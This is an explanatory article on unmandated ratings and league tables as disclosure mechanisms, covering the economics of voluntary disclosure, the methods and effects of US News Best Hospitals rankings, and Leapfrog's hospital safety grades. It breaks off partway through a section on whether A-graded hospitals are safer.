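# Unmandated Third-Party Ratings and League Tables as Disclosure Mechanisms

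## How a rating that no law requires can change behavior

An unmandated rating is a public score, grade or rank that an outside body gives an organization without being required or empowered by law to do so. Magazines rank hospitals and universities, insurers crash-test cars, charities grade companies on their carbon emissions, and nonprofits have begun to score the developers of AI systems. Ratings published as a ranked list form a league table, and the organization being rated is the rated party. The practice began in the United States in 1909, when John Moody published grades for bonds, as Dranove and Jin recount in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010). Consumers Union, the publisher of what became *Consumer Reports*, followed in 1936 with evaluations of milk, breakfast cereals, soap and stockings.

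Three older institutions do a similar job by other means. Mandated disclosure legally requires sellers to publish information, as American public companies have had to do with their financial statements since 1934. Regulatory inspection sends officials into businesses such as restaurants, which they can fine or close. In paid certification, the seller applies to a testing body and pays its fee, as makers of electrical fittings have done in the United States since 1894. A seller who expects to fail can simply not apply, and the public will not find out. An unmandated rater does not need an invitation, so it can name bad sellers as well as good ones. Bond rating, however, is close to certification, because issuers now choose and pay the agency that rates them.

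A rater with no legal mandate cannot demand documents or impose fines, so it has to rely on public records, its own tests, or surveys that the rated party can ignore. Dranove and Jin distinguish *U.S. News & World Report*, which can build rankings from public information, from the Leapfrog Group, whose hospital ratings need data from the hospitals themselves. A rater that uses public records doesn't have to ask the rated party for data, but those records often exist only because a law required someone to collect them.

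### From a published score to a changed decision

The most obvious way a rating can change behavior is through customers, who read the score and switch to a better provider. Health care researchers call this the selection pathway and have tested it extensively on hospitals. Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance*, reviewed 45 studies and concluded that most found positive effects, including on the choice of provider. But only three of the nine studies that examined choice alone reported a positive effect; two had mixed results, three found no effect and one found a negative effect. One of the three that found no effect was a randomized trial using Leapfrog's data, in which 6.8% of women in the intervention group selected a hospital with a low rate of caesarean deliveries, compared with 7.0% in the control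 group.

Purchasers and investors are better placed to act on ratings, since they buy in bulk and can pay people to analyze them. New York State has published death rates for heart surgeons since around 1990, and one study in the review by Prang and colleagues found that surgeons with higher death rates, adjusted for how sick their patients were, were less likely to win contracts. However, an account of the same program that Bevan and Hamblin quote in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (2009) reports that managed care companies did not use the data to reward good hospitals. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) interviewed employer coalitions and hospitals in eleven communities where the coalition had issued a hospital report card. Some cards prompted improvement, but others had less effect because the two sides fought over how to measure quality, whether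 to publish and whether to attach money to the result. Many large bond investors have their own rules requiring them to sell any bond whose grade drops below a set level, whether or not they agree with the downgrade.

Managers may also act to protect their organization's reputation, even if no customer leaves. The best evidence for this comes from Wisconsin, where no law required the rating. *How Financial and Reputational Incentives Can Be Used to Improve Medical Care* describes how a business alliance around Madison used a state database to rank 24 hospitals on deaths and complications. Its report marked eight as poor in maternity care and three as poor in cardiac care, and the alliance published it online, in the local newspaper and in libraries. Other hospitals in the state received a private report on their own performance, and a third group received none. *Does Publicizing Hospital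 Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) found that publicity led to more improvement work in low-scoring areas than private feedback did. Managers said they did not expect to lose market share, and the follow-up, *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005), found no shift of patients away from low-rated hospitals, though consumer surveys suggested that reputations had changed and care had improved in the clinical area the report covered. The publicly rated hospitals were all in one part of the state, so regional differences could explain some of the gap between the groups.

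From this work Hibbard's group drew four conditions for a report to have an effect: it must rank, reach a wide public, be easy to understand, and be published again later so that readers can see who has improved. Scotland did nearly the opposite from 1984, when its health service began circulating clinical outcome figures to hospitals while insisting that they were not a league table. Evaluators found that hospital staff rarely used the figures. In 2001 England introduced a government "star rating" of hospitals, which it extended to ambulance services a year later. All four countries of the United Kingdom wanted ambulances to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, but only England, which included the target in a public ranking, met it. Bevan and Hamblin attribute this to reputational damage. But chief executives of zero-star services also risked losing their jobs, a threat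 that a magazine or charity cannot make.

The staff and board of a rated organization can adopt the score as a goal in itself. In a survey of clinics that reported through a Wisconsin quality collaborative, those that focused on the published diabetes measures had 30% higher odds of starting at least one new diabetes program. Once the target is part of a plan or budget, it can change behavior even if nobody outside the organization reads the rating.

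Finally, regulators can use a private rater's work. When Moody's first published its grades, investors were free to ignore them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later began certifying which agencies may rate public bonds, and at that point a rating is no longer unmandated in any strong sense.

### Why silence should unravel

Most of these routes depend on information that the rated party holds. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, each set out a well-known economic argument that the rated party will disclose it even if no law requires it to.

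In a simple example, five firms have quality levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it for free. Buyers know that the five levels exist but cannot tell which firm is which. They pay one dollar per unit of proven quality, and they pay a silent firm based on the average quality of all the firms that are still silent.

| Firms still silent | Price of a silent firm | What the best silent firm gains by disclosing |
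|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | $2.50 | $1.50 |
| 1, 2, 3 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| 1, 2 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| 1 | $1.00 | nothing |

Firm 5 discloses first, because buyers would otherwise value it at the three-dollar average. Its disclosure lowers the average among the silent firms, which gives firm 4 a reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst firm has nothing to gain. This is the unraveling result. The rounds are only for illustration, since rational buyers can work through the whole sequence in their heads. Grossman shows that the result holds even for a single seller with no competitor. His example is a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. Buyers conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box, and that one who promises "at least six" has exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism,"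 meaning that the buyer assumes anything the seller leaves out is bad.

If markets worked that way, raters would only have to wait for the data. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, several of them strong, and observe that highly ranked hospitals advertise their ranks while average hospitals do not. Three of the ways the argument fails matter most for a rater.

Disclosure has a cost. Suppose that answering a long questionnaire takes staff time worth $1.25. Firms 5 and 4 still answer, since they gain $2.00 and $1.50. Firm 3 would gain only $1.00, so it stays silent with firms 1 and 2, and buyers pay $2.00 for each of the three. If the cost were only 40 cents, every firm except the worst would still answer. This fits the general point in *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) that a cost stops unraveling only if it is large enough to offset the benefits.

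Buyers may also fail to notice that a firm is silent, or may judge its silence too favorably. If they keep paying $3.00 for any silent firm, firms 1 and 2 can stay silent indefinitely. In a simple laboratory disclosure game, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*) found that senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and that many receivers were not skeptical enough about missing information unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Someone who chooses a hospital once in ten years doesn't get such feedback.

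Some firms do not know their own quality and so have nothing to disclose. In a market of ten firms, two at each of five levels, suppose only one firm at each level has measured itself. The informed firms at levels 1 and 2 can now stay silent, because nobody can tell whether a silent firm has bad results or none. A silent firm is then worth 18/7, or about $2.57, on average. The economist Ronald Dye made this argument in 1985, and *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) extends it to data that go stale. If certification costs anything, only firms with fresh observations certify.

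Voluntary disclosure can also fall short for smaller reasons. A teaching hospital whose beds are full gains little from a better reputation. A firm with a good result this year may fear having to publish a worse one next year. Both founding papers also assume that the seller cannot lie, but much of the data raters collect is self-reported by the rated parties and may go unchecked.

### What to do about a firm that does not answer

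Any rater that relies on a survey has to decide how to treat non-response, a refusal or failure to answer. It can leave the value blank or impute it, which means filling it in by rule, with an average or the lowest score.

A blank is the most honest entry, but it leaves readers to infer what it means, and the laboratory evidence suggests that many of them will not.

A rater that gives every silent firm the mean of the answers it has received encourages below-average firms to stay silent, even though the mean looks neutral. Suppose five firms would score 1 through 5. If all of them answer, the mean is 3, so firms 1 and 2 do better by dropping out. The mean of the remaining answers is then 4, so firm 3 leaves, which raises the mean to 4.5, and firm 4 leaves too. This is unraveling in reverse, and it ends with only firm 5 answering and all five firms receiving the top score.

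Giving nonresponders the lowest score treats silence as Milgrom's skeptical buyer would, so it works even on readers who never notice that an answer is missing. Leapfrog scores some missing answers this way, and CDP, a charity that runs climate questionnaires, gives an F to companies that do not respond. Under this rule, firm 3 in the earlier example answers the $1.25 questionnaire, because it nets $1.75 by answering and only $1.00 by staying silent. Penalties may also reinforce one another. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, find that when concealment is costly, disclosure by one party encourages disclosure by others, while a cost of disclosing has the opposite effect. Their model has several interested parties trying to sway one decision maker, so it applies to a hospital survey only by analogy.

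This rule makes the rating less accurate. Firm 2 still finds the questionnaire too expensive and receives a 1. An excellent firm that objects to the rater's methods also receives a 1, so the published number reflects both quality and willingness to cooperate. The rule also works only if people read the rating, because a bad grade from an obscure rater hurts a firm less than spending an afternoon filling out forms.

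### What goes into the number

Most raters score several items, called indicators, then weight and add them into a composite score. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few figures, so the seller presents the most flattering ones. A composite helps because the rater, rather than the seller, chooses which figures to include.

But the rater also picks the weights. Suppose it scores two hospitals out of 100 on their hand-washing policy and their infection rate. The policy is a process measure, which shows what an organization does or has in place. The infection rate is an outcome measure, which shows what happened. Hospital A gets 100 for its policy and 40 for infections; hospital B gets 60 and 70. With equal weights, A leads by 70 to 65. If infections count for 70% of the total, B leads by 67 to 58, though neither hospital has changed. Non-response can also raise a score.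 If A declines to report its infections and the rater averages only the reported measures, A scores 100.

Patients care about outcomes, but outcomes depend on which patients a hospital treats. Florence Nightingale published hospital death rates in the nineteenth century, and Bevan and Hamblin note that she foresaw the main problems: poor allowance for the type of patient, manipulation of the data, and reliance on deaths alone. Process measures are easier to check and quicker to change. They are also easier to satisfy on paper, since a hospital can have a written hand-washing policy that its staff do not follow.

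Reactivity is people changing their behavior because they are being measured and ranked. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder documented it in fieldwork at law schools. Gaming is raising a score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure.

After New York began to report on heart bypass surgery, the risk-adjusted death rate fell 41%, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* cites this drop as among the most influential findings in favor of publication. But Dranove and Jin cite other research that found report cards of this kind encourage providers to avoid the sickest patients. A surgeon can lower their published death rate by operating better or by turning away the hardest cases, and how easily outsiders can tell which happened depends on how well the rater adjusts for the patients each surgeon accepted.

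## US News Best Hospitals and how hospitals respond to it

In 1990 *U.S. News & World Report*, then a weekly news magazine, surveyed physicians about hospitals in their fields and published the results as "America's Best Hospitals." In *Methodology*, Olmsted, Geisen and colleagues (2017) describe the purpose as finding medical centers for patients whose illnesses pose unusual challenges, so the rankings were not meant for someone choosing where to have a routine hernia repair. In 1993 the magazine hired the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago to add data on deaths, staffing and technology.

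US News published the 37th edition of Best Hospitals on August 4, 2026. Advisory Board's *US News unveils this year's list of top hospitals* (2026) reports that US News evaluated almost 4,500 hospitals and gave 16% of them an award of some kind. It ranks the top 50 hospitals nationally in each of 14 specialties and separately rates hospitals on 23 procedures and conditions, such as hip fracture and kidney failure. Hospitals don't apply to be included. Most of the data come from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, whose claims show what a hospital did for each patient and how the patient fared.

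### How US News builds a specialty score

Advisory Board's *US News names the 'best hospitals' in the US this year* (2025) lists the rules for qualifying for the 2025–26 edition. A hospital had to meet at least one of four criteria, which were membership in the Association of American Medical Colleges, a medical school affiliation, at least 200 staffed beds, or at least 100 beds and four or more key technologies. It also had to treat enough patients in the specialty. A hospital that fell short on volume could still qualify if at least 1% of the specialists who answered US News's surveys over three years had nominated it. Of the 4,400 hospitals, 2,216 were eligible in at least one specialty that US News scores from data.

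The score then combined up to five kinds of indicator:

| 2025–26 weights | Outcomes | Structure | Expert opinion | Patient experience | Public transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most data-driven specialties | 45% | 35% | 15% | 5% | none |
| Cardiology, neurology, obstetrics and pulmonology | 45% | 35% | 12% | 5% | 3% |
| Rehabilitation | 30% | 38% | 32% | none | none |

The main outcomes US News measures are deaths and the share of patients who go home rather than to a nursing home, both adjusted for risk. In the simplest version of risk adjustment, a statistical model predicts how many of a hospital's patients would have died at an average hospital, given their ages and illnesses. If the model predicts 25 deaths and 20 patients die, the hospital's ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 0.8, which is better than expected.

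Structure means resources, such as nurses per bed, intensive-care specialists and advanced equipment. Patient experience comes from a federal survey of discharged patients, which US News added to the score in 2019. For expert opinion, US News asks board-certified physicians to name up to five hospitals that have the most expertise in their specialty, or to which they would send their sickest patients, ignoring cost and location. US News ranks hospitals in ophthalmology, psychiatry and rheumatology solely on three years of physicians' survey answers.

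US News also names an Honor Roll of 20 hospitals, which it lists alphabetically. Hospitals earn points for specialty ranks and procedure ratings, and the 2026 cutoff was 307 of a possible 556 points, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US News' 2025-26 Best Hospitals lists home in on outcomes*.

Because US News relies on federal records, it scores the NYU Langone hospitals in Manhattan, Mineola and Patchogue, which share one Medicare certification number, as a single facility (Ocasio and Ledda, 2026, *Long Island hospitals NYU Langone, Northwell receive top marks*). A patient in Patchogue therefore cannot learn from the top-20 rank how the local hospital performs.

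### The 2026 change of method

For the 2026–27 edition, US News gave outcomes more weight in every data-driven specialty. The biggest change was in cardiology and heart surgery, where 41 outcome measures now make up 80% of the score, up from 45%. According to *US News revises Best Hospitals methodology* in Becker's Hospital Review, US News also removed the physician survey, patient volume, trauma-center status and Magnet status (a nursing credential) from that specialty's score. Patient experience is still part of the score.

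In several other specialties, US News dropped structure measures, including nurse staffing, that it had taken from the American Hospital Association's annual survey, which hospitals fill in themselves. It replaced nurse staffing with patients' reports of how well nurses communicated, a change that Becker's Hospital Review's *US News to update adult specialty rankings methodology* described in advance. These are different measures, since a ward with too few nurses can still have nurses who explain things well. Volume still counts in some specialties, including orthopedics, but it has less weight than before.

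Ben Harder, who runs the rankings, told Southwick (2026), in *More small hospitals recognized among U.S. News Best Hospitals of 2026*, that the new list has twice as many hospitals with fewer than 200 beds as the last one. He said US News no longer needs volume as a proxy in cardiology because it can look at results directly. Until then, larger hospitals had tended to rank higher. Sankisa, Tatum and colleagues (2024), in *Leadership Practices, Organization Structure, and Other Factors*, studied 546 hospital systems and standalone hospitals in the 2022–23 edition and found a correlation of 0.74 between rank and the number of beds in the system's top hospital. This is partly because they ranked hospitals by adding up specialty scores, and big hospitals have scores in more specialties.

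The drawback of dropping volume is that small hospitals have noisier results. If a hospital does 50 bypass operations a year and an average surgeon would lose 2% of those patients, it should expect one death, and whether it has none or two may be luck. Pooling 41 measures and pulling small samples toward the average both reduce the noise, but some of the newly listed hospitals may still drop off again by chance.

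Harder told Healthcare Innovation's *Hospital Rankings According to U.S. News* that this year's top eight heart hospitals are the same as last year's, despite the new weights. This is reassuring evidence that the ranking is stable, but it doesn't show that the physician survey was a good measure, because the survey counted for only 12% of the heart score last year.

### Do patients follow the ranks?

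Most research on whether patients choose hospitals by published quality data has found weak or mixed effects. The US News rankings are the main exception, and the evidence comes from the economist Devin Pope's *Reacting to Rankings* (2008), which the *Journal of Health Economics* published the following year. Pope used records of every hospital stay in California from 1998 to 2004 and records from a sample of hospitals in other states from 1994 to 2002. He concentrated on Medicare patients because hospitals cannot change Medicare's prices when their rank changes, and because Medicare patients, unlike many privately insured people, can go to almost any hospital.

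For each ranked hospital and specialty, Pope counted the patients admitted between January and June, nearly all of whom could have seen the previous fall's ranking. He had 446 observations in eight specialties, 212 of them from California. On average, a hospital treated 342 Medicare patients in the specialty over the six months, including 120 non-emergency patients.

A plain comparison of high-ranked and low-ranked hospitals would be useless here, because famous hospitals attract patients for many reasons. Pope instead compared each hospital's specialty with itself in other years. His model has this form:

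log(patients) = usual level for that hospital and specialty + effect of the year + *b* × last fall's rank + error

The first term controls for anything permanent about the hospital, such as its location or fame, and the second controls for national trends. With both included, hospitals got more patients than usual after their rank went up. Moving up one place in the national ranking brought 0.88% more non-emergency patients, and revenue rose by about as much. Passing another ranked hospital in the same state brought 6.8% more of these patients, although that usually takes a climb of several national places. The estimate was positive in all seven specialties that had enough data to test separately, and largest for heart care.

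Something else could have affected both a hospital's rank and its patient volume. For example, a hospital might open a new cancer wing, which raises its score and fills its beds at the same time. Pope ran three checks for this.

He first looked at emergency patients, who rarely have time to check the rankings. If population growth or a hospital expansion explained the result, emergency admissions should have risen too. They did not change significantly, and most of the estimates were slightly negative. This check is good at ruling out local growth, but weaker at ruling out a real improvement at the hospital that referring doctors hear about, since that would also bring in scheduled patients without changing emergency admissions.

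The second check uses timing to test that possibility. The statistics behind each ranking were one to three years old when it appeared, so patients responding to better care rather than to the magazine should have started to arrive before publication. Pope added the next ranking, not yet published, to the model. Its effect on patient numbers was less than half that of the published ranking, and its effect on revenue was close to zero or negative.

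Pope's last check used the quality score that US News prints next to each rank. Two hospitals can have nearly the same score and still be one place apart. In 1998 the University of California, San Francisco fell from sixth to eighth in digestive disorders, behind UCLA. A few years later the gap between the two hospitals' scores changed by the same amount, but their ranks stayed the same. If patients cared about underlying quality, both events should have had the same effect. When Pope controlled for the score, the effect of rank stayed about the same size, though it was less precisely estimated. People apparently responded to the rank and ignored the more informative score.

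The average hospital in the sample moved 5.49 places a year in each specialty, which corresponds to a change of about 5% in non-emergency Medicare patients, or around six patients per specialty in half a year. Across the sample, Pope estimated that 1,788 patients and $76 million had moved from hospitals that fell in the rankings to hospitals that rose. His sample covered about a tenth of all the rankings, so he scaled these figures up to more than 15,000 patients and $750 million nationally over roughly ten years. This method assumes that the rest of the country behaved like the sample, which was nearly half Californian. The dollar figure is probably also too high, because the California records show what hospitals charged, and Medicare generally pays less.

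Pope could not tell whether patients or their doctors were reading the rankings, because either would produce the same numbers. Hospitals that rise in the rankings also advertise it, so some patients may have responded to the advertising. These distinctions hardly matter to a hospital's managers, since a better rank brings in business in every case.

### How much of the rank was reputation

Pope's results show that demand follows perceived quality. To see whether it also followed actual quality, he examined what determined the scores behind the ranks. US News stated at the time that reputation, mortality and other hospital characteristics each counted for a third of the score. In the 2000 rankings, however, reputation alone explained 95% of the variation in scores across 350 hospital specialties. Risk-adjusted mortality alone explained less than 1%, and higher mortality was associated with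 slightly higher scores.

Even when two indicators have equal weights, one that varies much more than the other can dominate the ranking. In a hypothetical ranking, survival and reputation each count for half of a hospital's score. Death rates differ little between good hospitals, so survival scores range only from 80 to 90, while reputation scores range from 0 to 70. Hospital A has the lowest survival score, 80, and the highest reputation score, 70, so it averages 75. Hospital B scores 90 for survival and 10 for reputation, so it averages 50 and ranks 25 points behind Hospital A.

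Pope estimates that a hospital that cut its deaths from the expected number to 20% below it, with its reputation unchanged, would have gained about 1.2 points. It would have gained almost the same if one more physician in every hundred surveyed had named it. So the patients in his study were mostly responding to changes in what specialists said about hospitals, and Pope claims only that people respond to changes in *perceived* quality.

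Ashwini Sehgal, a physician at Case Western Reserve University, made the same point in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2010. Ranking hospitals by reputation alone produced the same first-place hospital as US News in every specialty and 91% of the same top-ten hospitals. Among the top 50 hospitals, reputation had little relationship with objective measures of quality. *US News and World Report Cancer Hospital Rankings* later found that reputation accounted for 85% of the variation among cancer hospitals.

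The case for keeping a survey is that other specialists may know about a doctor's judgment, such as whether a surgeon knows when not to operate, while claims data contain little information about it. US News uses expert opinion as its measure of the process of care. But a specialist in Ohio has seldom watched anyone work at a hospital in California, and may be repeating the last ranking.

US News has since cut the survey's weight from a third to 27.5% for adult hospitals in 2017–18, according to *Correlations Between Hospitals' Social Media Presence and Reputation Score and Ranking*, and to 15% or less in most data-driven specialties by 2025. The weight is now zero in cardiology. In 2025, US News also stopped using expert opinion for its regional awards and began basing them on its procedure and condition ratings, according to Fierce Healthcare's *U.S. News releases 2025-26 Best Hospitals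 lists, revamps regional rankings*.

A hospital can rank very differently under the two methods. In 2026 Johns Hopkins Hospital ranked first in rheumatology, which the survey alone decides, for the 22nd year in a row, and 27th in cardiology, where the survey no longer counts, according to the hospital's own announcement (Bennett, 2026, *2026-2027 U.S. News & World Report Best Hospitals by Specialty Rankings*). Hopkins may be better at rheumatology than at heart care, but a reader can't tell because the rheumatology ranking includes no outcome data.

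### Are the ranked hospitals better?

In a 2007 paper on Medicare patients with heart attacks, Oliver Wang, Harlan Krumholz and colleagues compared 50 hospitals on the US News heart list with 3,813 others. After adjustment for risk, 16.0% of patients at the ranked hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. The two groups overlapped considerably. Thirty-five ranked hospitals were in the best quarter of all hospitals, but four were in the worst. A 1999 study of heart attacks by Jersey Chen and colleagues had linked much of the ranked hospitals' advantage to their greater use of aspirin and beta blockers, two cheap drugs that any hospital could have prescribed.

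Wang, Wadhera and Bhatt (2018), in *Association of Rankings With Cardiovascular Outcomes at Top-Ranked Hospitals vs Nonranked Hospitals*, repeated the analysis for three conditions and added readmissions and patient satisfaction. They used Medicare data from 2014 to 2017 to compare the 50 top-ranked heart hospitals of 2018–19 with up to 3,502 others.

| Measure | Top-ranked | Nonranked | Statistically significant? |
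|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, heart attack | 11.9% | 13.2% | yes |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart failure | 9.5% | 11.9% | yes |
| Deaths within 30 days, bypass surgery | 2.3% | 3.3% | yes |
| Readmissions within 30 days, heart attack | 16.7% | 16.5% | no |
| Readmissions within 30 days, heart failure | 21.0% | 19.2% | yes |
| Readmissions within 30 days, bypass surgery | 14.1% | 13.7% | no |
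| Patient satisfaction, stars out of five | 3.9 | 3.3 | yes |

Ranked hospitals have 24 fewer deaths per thousand heart failure patients, which is a large difference. They also have higher readmission rates, and the paper concludes that readmission may be a poor measure of quality. That is plausible, because a patient who would have died at a weaker hospital can survive and then be readmitted. But this conclusion also favors hospitals with high readmission rates, and the data can't rule out that ranked hospitals are worse at preparing heart failure patients to go home.

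The 2018 comparison is partly circular. US News already used Medicare deaths to choose the top 50, so those hospitals would be expected to have fewer of them. The 2007 result is more informative because reputation dominated the rankings then, and the ranked hospitals still did better. Together with Sehgal's finding, it suggests that physicians could identify a group of above-average hospitals, but that the order within the group, which the patients in Pope's study were reacting to, meant little.

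The pattern extends beyond heart care. *Clinical Outcomes, Costs, and Value of Surgery Among Older Patients* matched patients who had colon cancer surgery at ranked hospitals with similar patients elsewhere. Those at ranked hospitals had better outcomes, with the largest benefit among the sickest, but their care also cost more. None of these studies assigned patients to hospitals at random, so people who travel to a famous hospital may be healthier in ways the records miss.

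### What hospitals do about it

Advertising is the easiest response to document. Pope cites a survey from the mid-1990s in which more than 85% of hospital chief executives knew of the rankings and had used them in advertising. In a later survey he cites, 16 of the 17 highest-ranked hospitals said they advertised for patients. Southwick (2026), in *U.S. News releases 2026 Best Hospitals*, reports that hospitals now put their placements on billboards and in social media ads. Many hospitals carry a badge that US News licenses for a fee. San Francisco's city attorney has investigated this arrangement.

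MedStar Health's *What Our Top 20 Heart Care Rankings Mean for Your Health* is a typical advertisement. It announces that MedStar Washington Hospital Center has risen from 31st to 16th in heart care, and presents the rise as a testament to the hospital's quality and safety. It also explains that US News changed its method that year. The rise may owe more to that change than to better care. The page also praises the hospital's Magnet status, which US News had just dropped from the heart score.

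Many hospitals have also campaigned for votes by sending their physicians and alumni reminders and instructions for the survey, which US News has run largely through Doximity, an online network for doctors. Campaigning was a sensible use of managers' time when one extra nomination per hundred physicians counted as much in the rankings as a 20% cut in deaths. It still makes sense in the three specialties ranked only by survey, but it is now pointless in cardiology.

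Because outcomes count for more in the ranking, hospitals have more reason to look at how they record diagnoses. If the hospital above, with 20 deaths against 25 expected, documents every patient's diabetes, kidney disease and malnutrition more thoroughly, the model may raise the expected number to 28. The ratio then falls from 0.80 to 0.71 with no change in patients or deaths. Some of this is honest correction of sloppy records and some is gaming, but claims data look the same in both cases. In New York, hospitals similarly began recording far more chronic lung disease and heart failure among bypass patients after the state started publishing surgeons' death rates, Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld reported in 1995.

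Harder is confident in the adjustment. In an interview for Southwick (2026), in *How U.S. News weighs risk and outcomes for Best Hospitals*, he said that the top-ranked hospitals are mostly referral centers that take the sickest patients, and that hospitals which avoid risk don't do well. This shows that a hospital can take hard cases and still rank highly, but not that the adjustment is the right size, because a model that gave too much credit for recorded illness would also put referral centers on top. US News publishes statistics on how well its models perform, which are better evidence on that point.

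Large academic hospitals commonly have a committee or a team of analysts that studies the US News method each year, and the same people may be improving care, coding or both. Mass General Brigham's *Outcomes-Driven Approach Affirmed Amidst Heart and Vascular Rankings Shift* credits its hospitals' net improvement in the 2026 heart rankings to a system-wide quality program, including new safety rounds in cardiac surgery. A rater would hope for this kind of response, but the announcement gives no figures, and the rounds began only a little over a year earlier. If US News's data are still as old at publication as they were when Pope studied the rankings, most of the operations behind the 2026 rank took place before the rounds started. Such delays weaken the incentive to improve care, because a hospital that makes surgery safer this year may wait two or three years for its rank to reflect the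 change, while a vote drive or a billboard works immediately.

### Penn tries to leave

In June 2023 the University of Pennsylvania's health system announced it would stop taking part in Best Hospitals. Kevin Mahoney, its chief executive, argued that the best hospital depends on the individual patient's needs, which a ranking cannot capture. The system said it would publish information about its outcomes instead.

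US News kept ranking Penn without its cooperation. The system's flagship made the Honor Roll in 2025 and 2026 and ranked first in Philadelphia both years. The magazine gets its death rates from Medicare claims, which Penn must submit to receive Medicare's payments, and physicians at other hospitals can still name Penn in the magazine's survey.

Penn differs from the silent firms in the disclosure models, which hold information that the buyer needs. Penn held very little that US News could not get elsewhere, so its refusal did not hide bad results or deprive it of a good rank. Hospitals can withhold even less under the 2026 method, because US News no longer uses the staffing and technology figures that they reported to their own trade association.

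## Leapfrog hospital safety grades and the penalty for not answering

US News could keep ranking Penn because the data it needed was already in Medicare's records. The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that grades hospitals on safety, also wants information that no public record contains, such as whether a hospital's prescribing software catches dangerous orders. It has to ask hospitals for this information, and they can ignore the request.

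Employers and other large purchasers of health care founded Leapfrog in 2000 (Southwick, 2026, *Leapfrog Group's legal battle over hospital report cards*). A year earlier, the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* had estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed 44,000 to 98,000 Americans a year. Big employers were paying for much of this care, and the founders thought they could demand safety from hospitals as they would from any other supplier. They started with three standards, which they called leaps: doctors should order drugs through a computer that checks for mistakes, critical-care specialists should staff intensive-care units, and patients should have certain high-risk operations at hospitals that do many of them. Member companies were supposed to tell their workers which hospitals met the standards and steer business toward them.

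The Leapfrog Group started its hospital survey in 2001 to find out which hospitals qualified. The survey is voluntary and free for hospitals, but Leah Binder, Leapfrog's chief executive, estimates that it takes about two weeks of staff work. Hospitals and health plans can advise Leapfrog but cannot sit on its board.

The letter grades, which are meant for patients, came later, in June 2012. Leapfrog issues them every spring and fall, and The Leapfrog Group's *Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grade Town Hall Call* (2026) counts spring 2026 as the 29th release. For most of that time, a hospital got a grade whether or not it had answered the survey. The Leapfrog Group's *About the Grade* lists the exceptions, for which Leapfrog cannot calculate a grade. They include veterans' hospitals, children's hospitals and small rural "critical access" hospitals.

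### From 22 measures to a letter

Donald Middlebrooks, a federal judge in South Florida who ruled against Leapfrog's grading method, gave one of the clearest accounts of it in a March 2026 trial order that accompanies the Eleventh Circuit's *Civil Docketing Notice* (2026). Leapfrog scores hospitals on up to 22 measures. Ten measure outcomes, such as falls and infections, and twelve measure structure and process, such as hand hygiene and patients' ratings of nurses' communication. Each group makes up half the grade.

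If a hospital skips the survey, Medicare data can supply all ten outcome measures but only five of the twelve structure and process measures. Even those five depend on what the government chooses to publish. When Medicare's administrators paused reporting on how quickly staff respond to patients, Leapfrog dropped that measure for fall 2026 and gave nurse communication more weight.

The measures come in different units, so Leapfrog converts each result into a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the hospital and the average. (The standard deviation is a measure of how widely hospitals differ.) Leapfrog's expert panel set out the calculation in a peer-reviewed paper soon after the grades began:

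z = (hospital's result − average result) / standard deviation

score = 3 + the sum of (weight × z) over all measures

The sign is reversed for infections and other harms, so a positive z always means better than average. If the average hospital scores 80 for hand hygiene, with a standard deviation of 20, a hospital that scores 100 has a z of 1. Hand hygiene has a weight of 5%, so this adds 0.05 to the hospital's total. An average hospital's total is about 3.0, and The Leapfrog Group (2026) gives a range of roughly 1.2 to 3.9 for that spring.

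Each weight comes from three judgments: how strong the evidence for the measure is, how much room hospitals have to improve on it, and how much it affects patients. Leapfrog multiplies the last two and adds the first. The Leapfrog Group (2025) projected these weights for 2026 for the seven measures that only the survey can supply:

| Measure | Evidence | Opportunity | Impact | Share of grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
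| Computerized prescribing | 2 | 1.43 | 3 | 6.3% |
| Bar-code checks when giving drugs | 2 | 1.37 | 3 | 6.1% |
| Specialists in intensive care | 2 | 1.67 | 3 | 7.0% |
| Hand hygiene | 2 | 1.49 | 2 | 5.0% |
| Nursing hours per patient | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 4.8% |
| Safety feedback and intervention | 1 | 1.12 | 2 | 3.2% |
| Safety leadership | 1 | 1.06 | 2 | 3.1% |

For computerized prescribing, the sum is 2 + 1.43 × 3 = 6.29. The raw numbers for the structure and process measures happen to add up to about 50, so they are nearly percentages.

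Leapfrog then converts the score into a letter grade. In fall 2026 a hospital needed 3.202 for an A, and a score below 1.837 was an F (Castro, 2026, *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital*). These fixed cut-offs can make a tiny difference look large. In spring 2026 the University of Virginia's hospital scored 3.18 and got a B (The Cavalier Daily, 2026, *University Medical Center nears top safety grade, looks to improve in November*). A hospital 0.02 points short could earn an A by improving its hand hygiene score alone by 0.4 standard deviations.

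### Whether an A hospital is safer

In 2009, before the letter grades existed, Leslie Kernisan and colleagues compared hospitals' scores on the "safe practices" part of the Leapfrog survey, which hospitals fill in themselves, with their patients' death rates. They could match scores to death rates for 155 of the 1,075 hospitals that had answered. From the lowest-scoring quarter of hospitals to the highest, the risk-adjusted death rates were 1.97%, 2.04%, 1.96% and 2.00%, so a better score did not predict fewer deaths.

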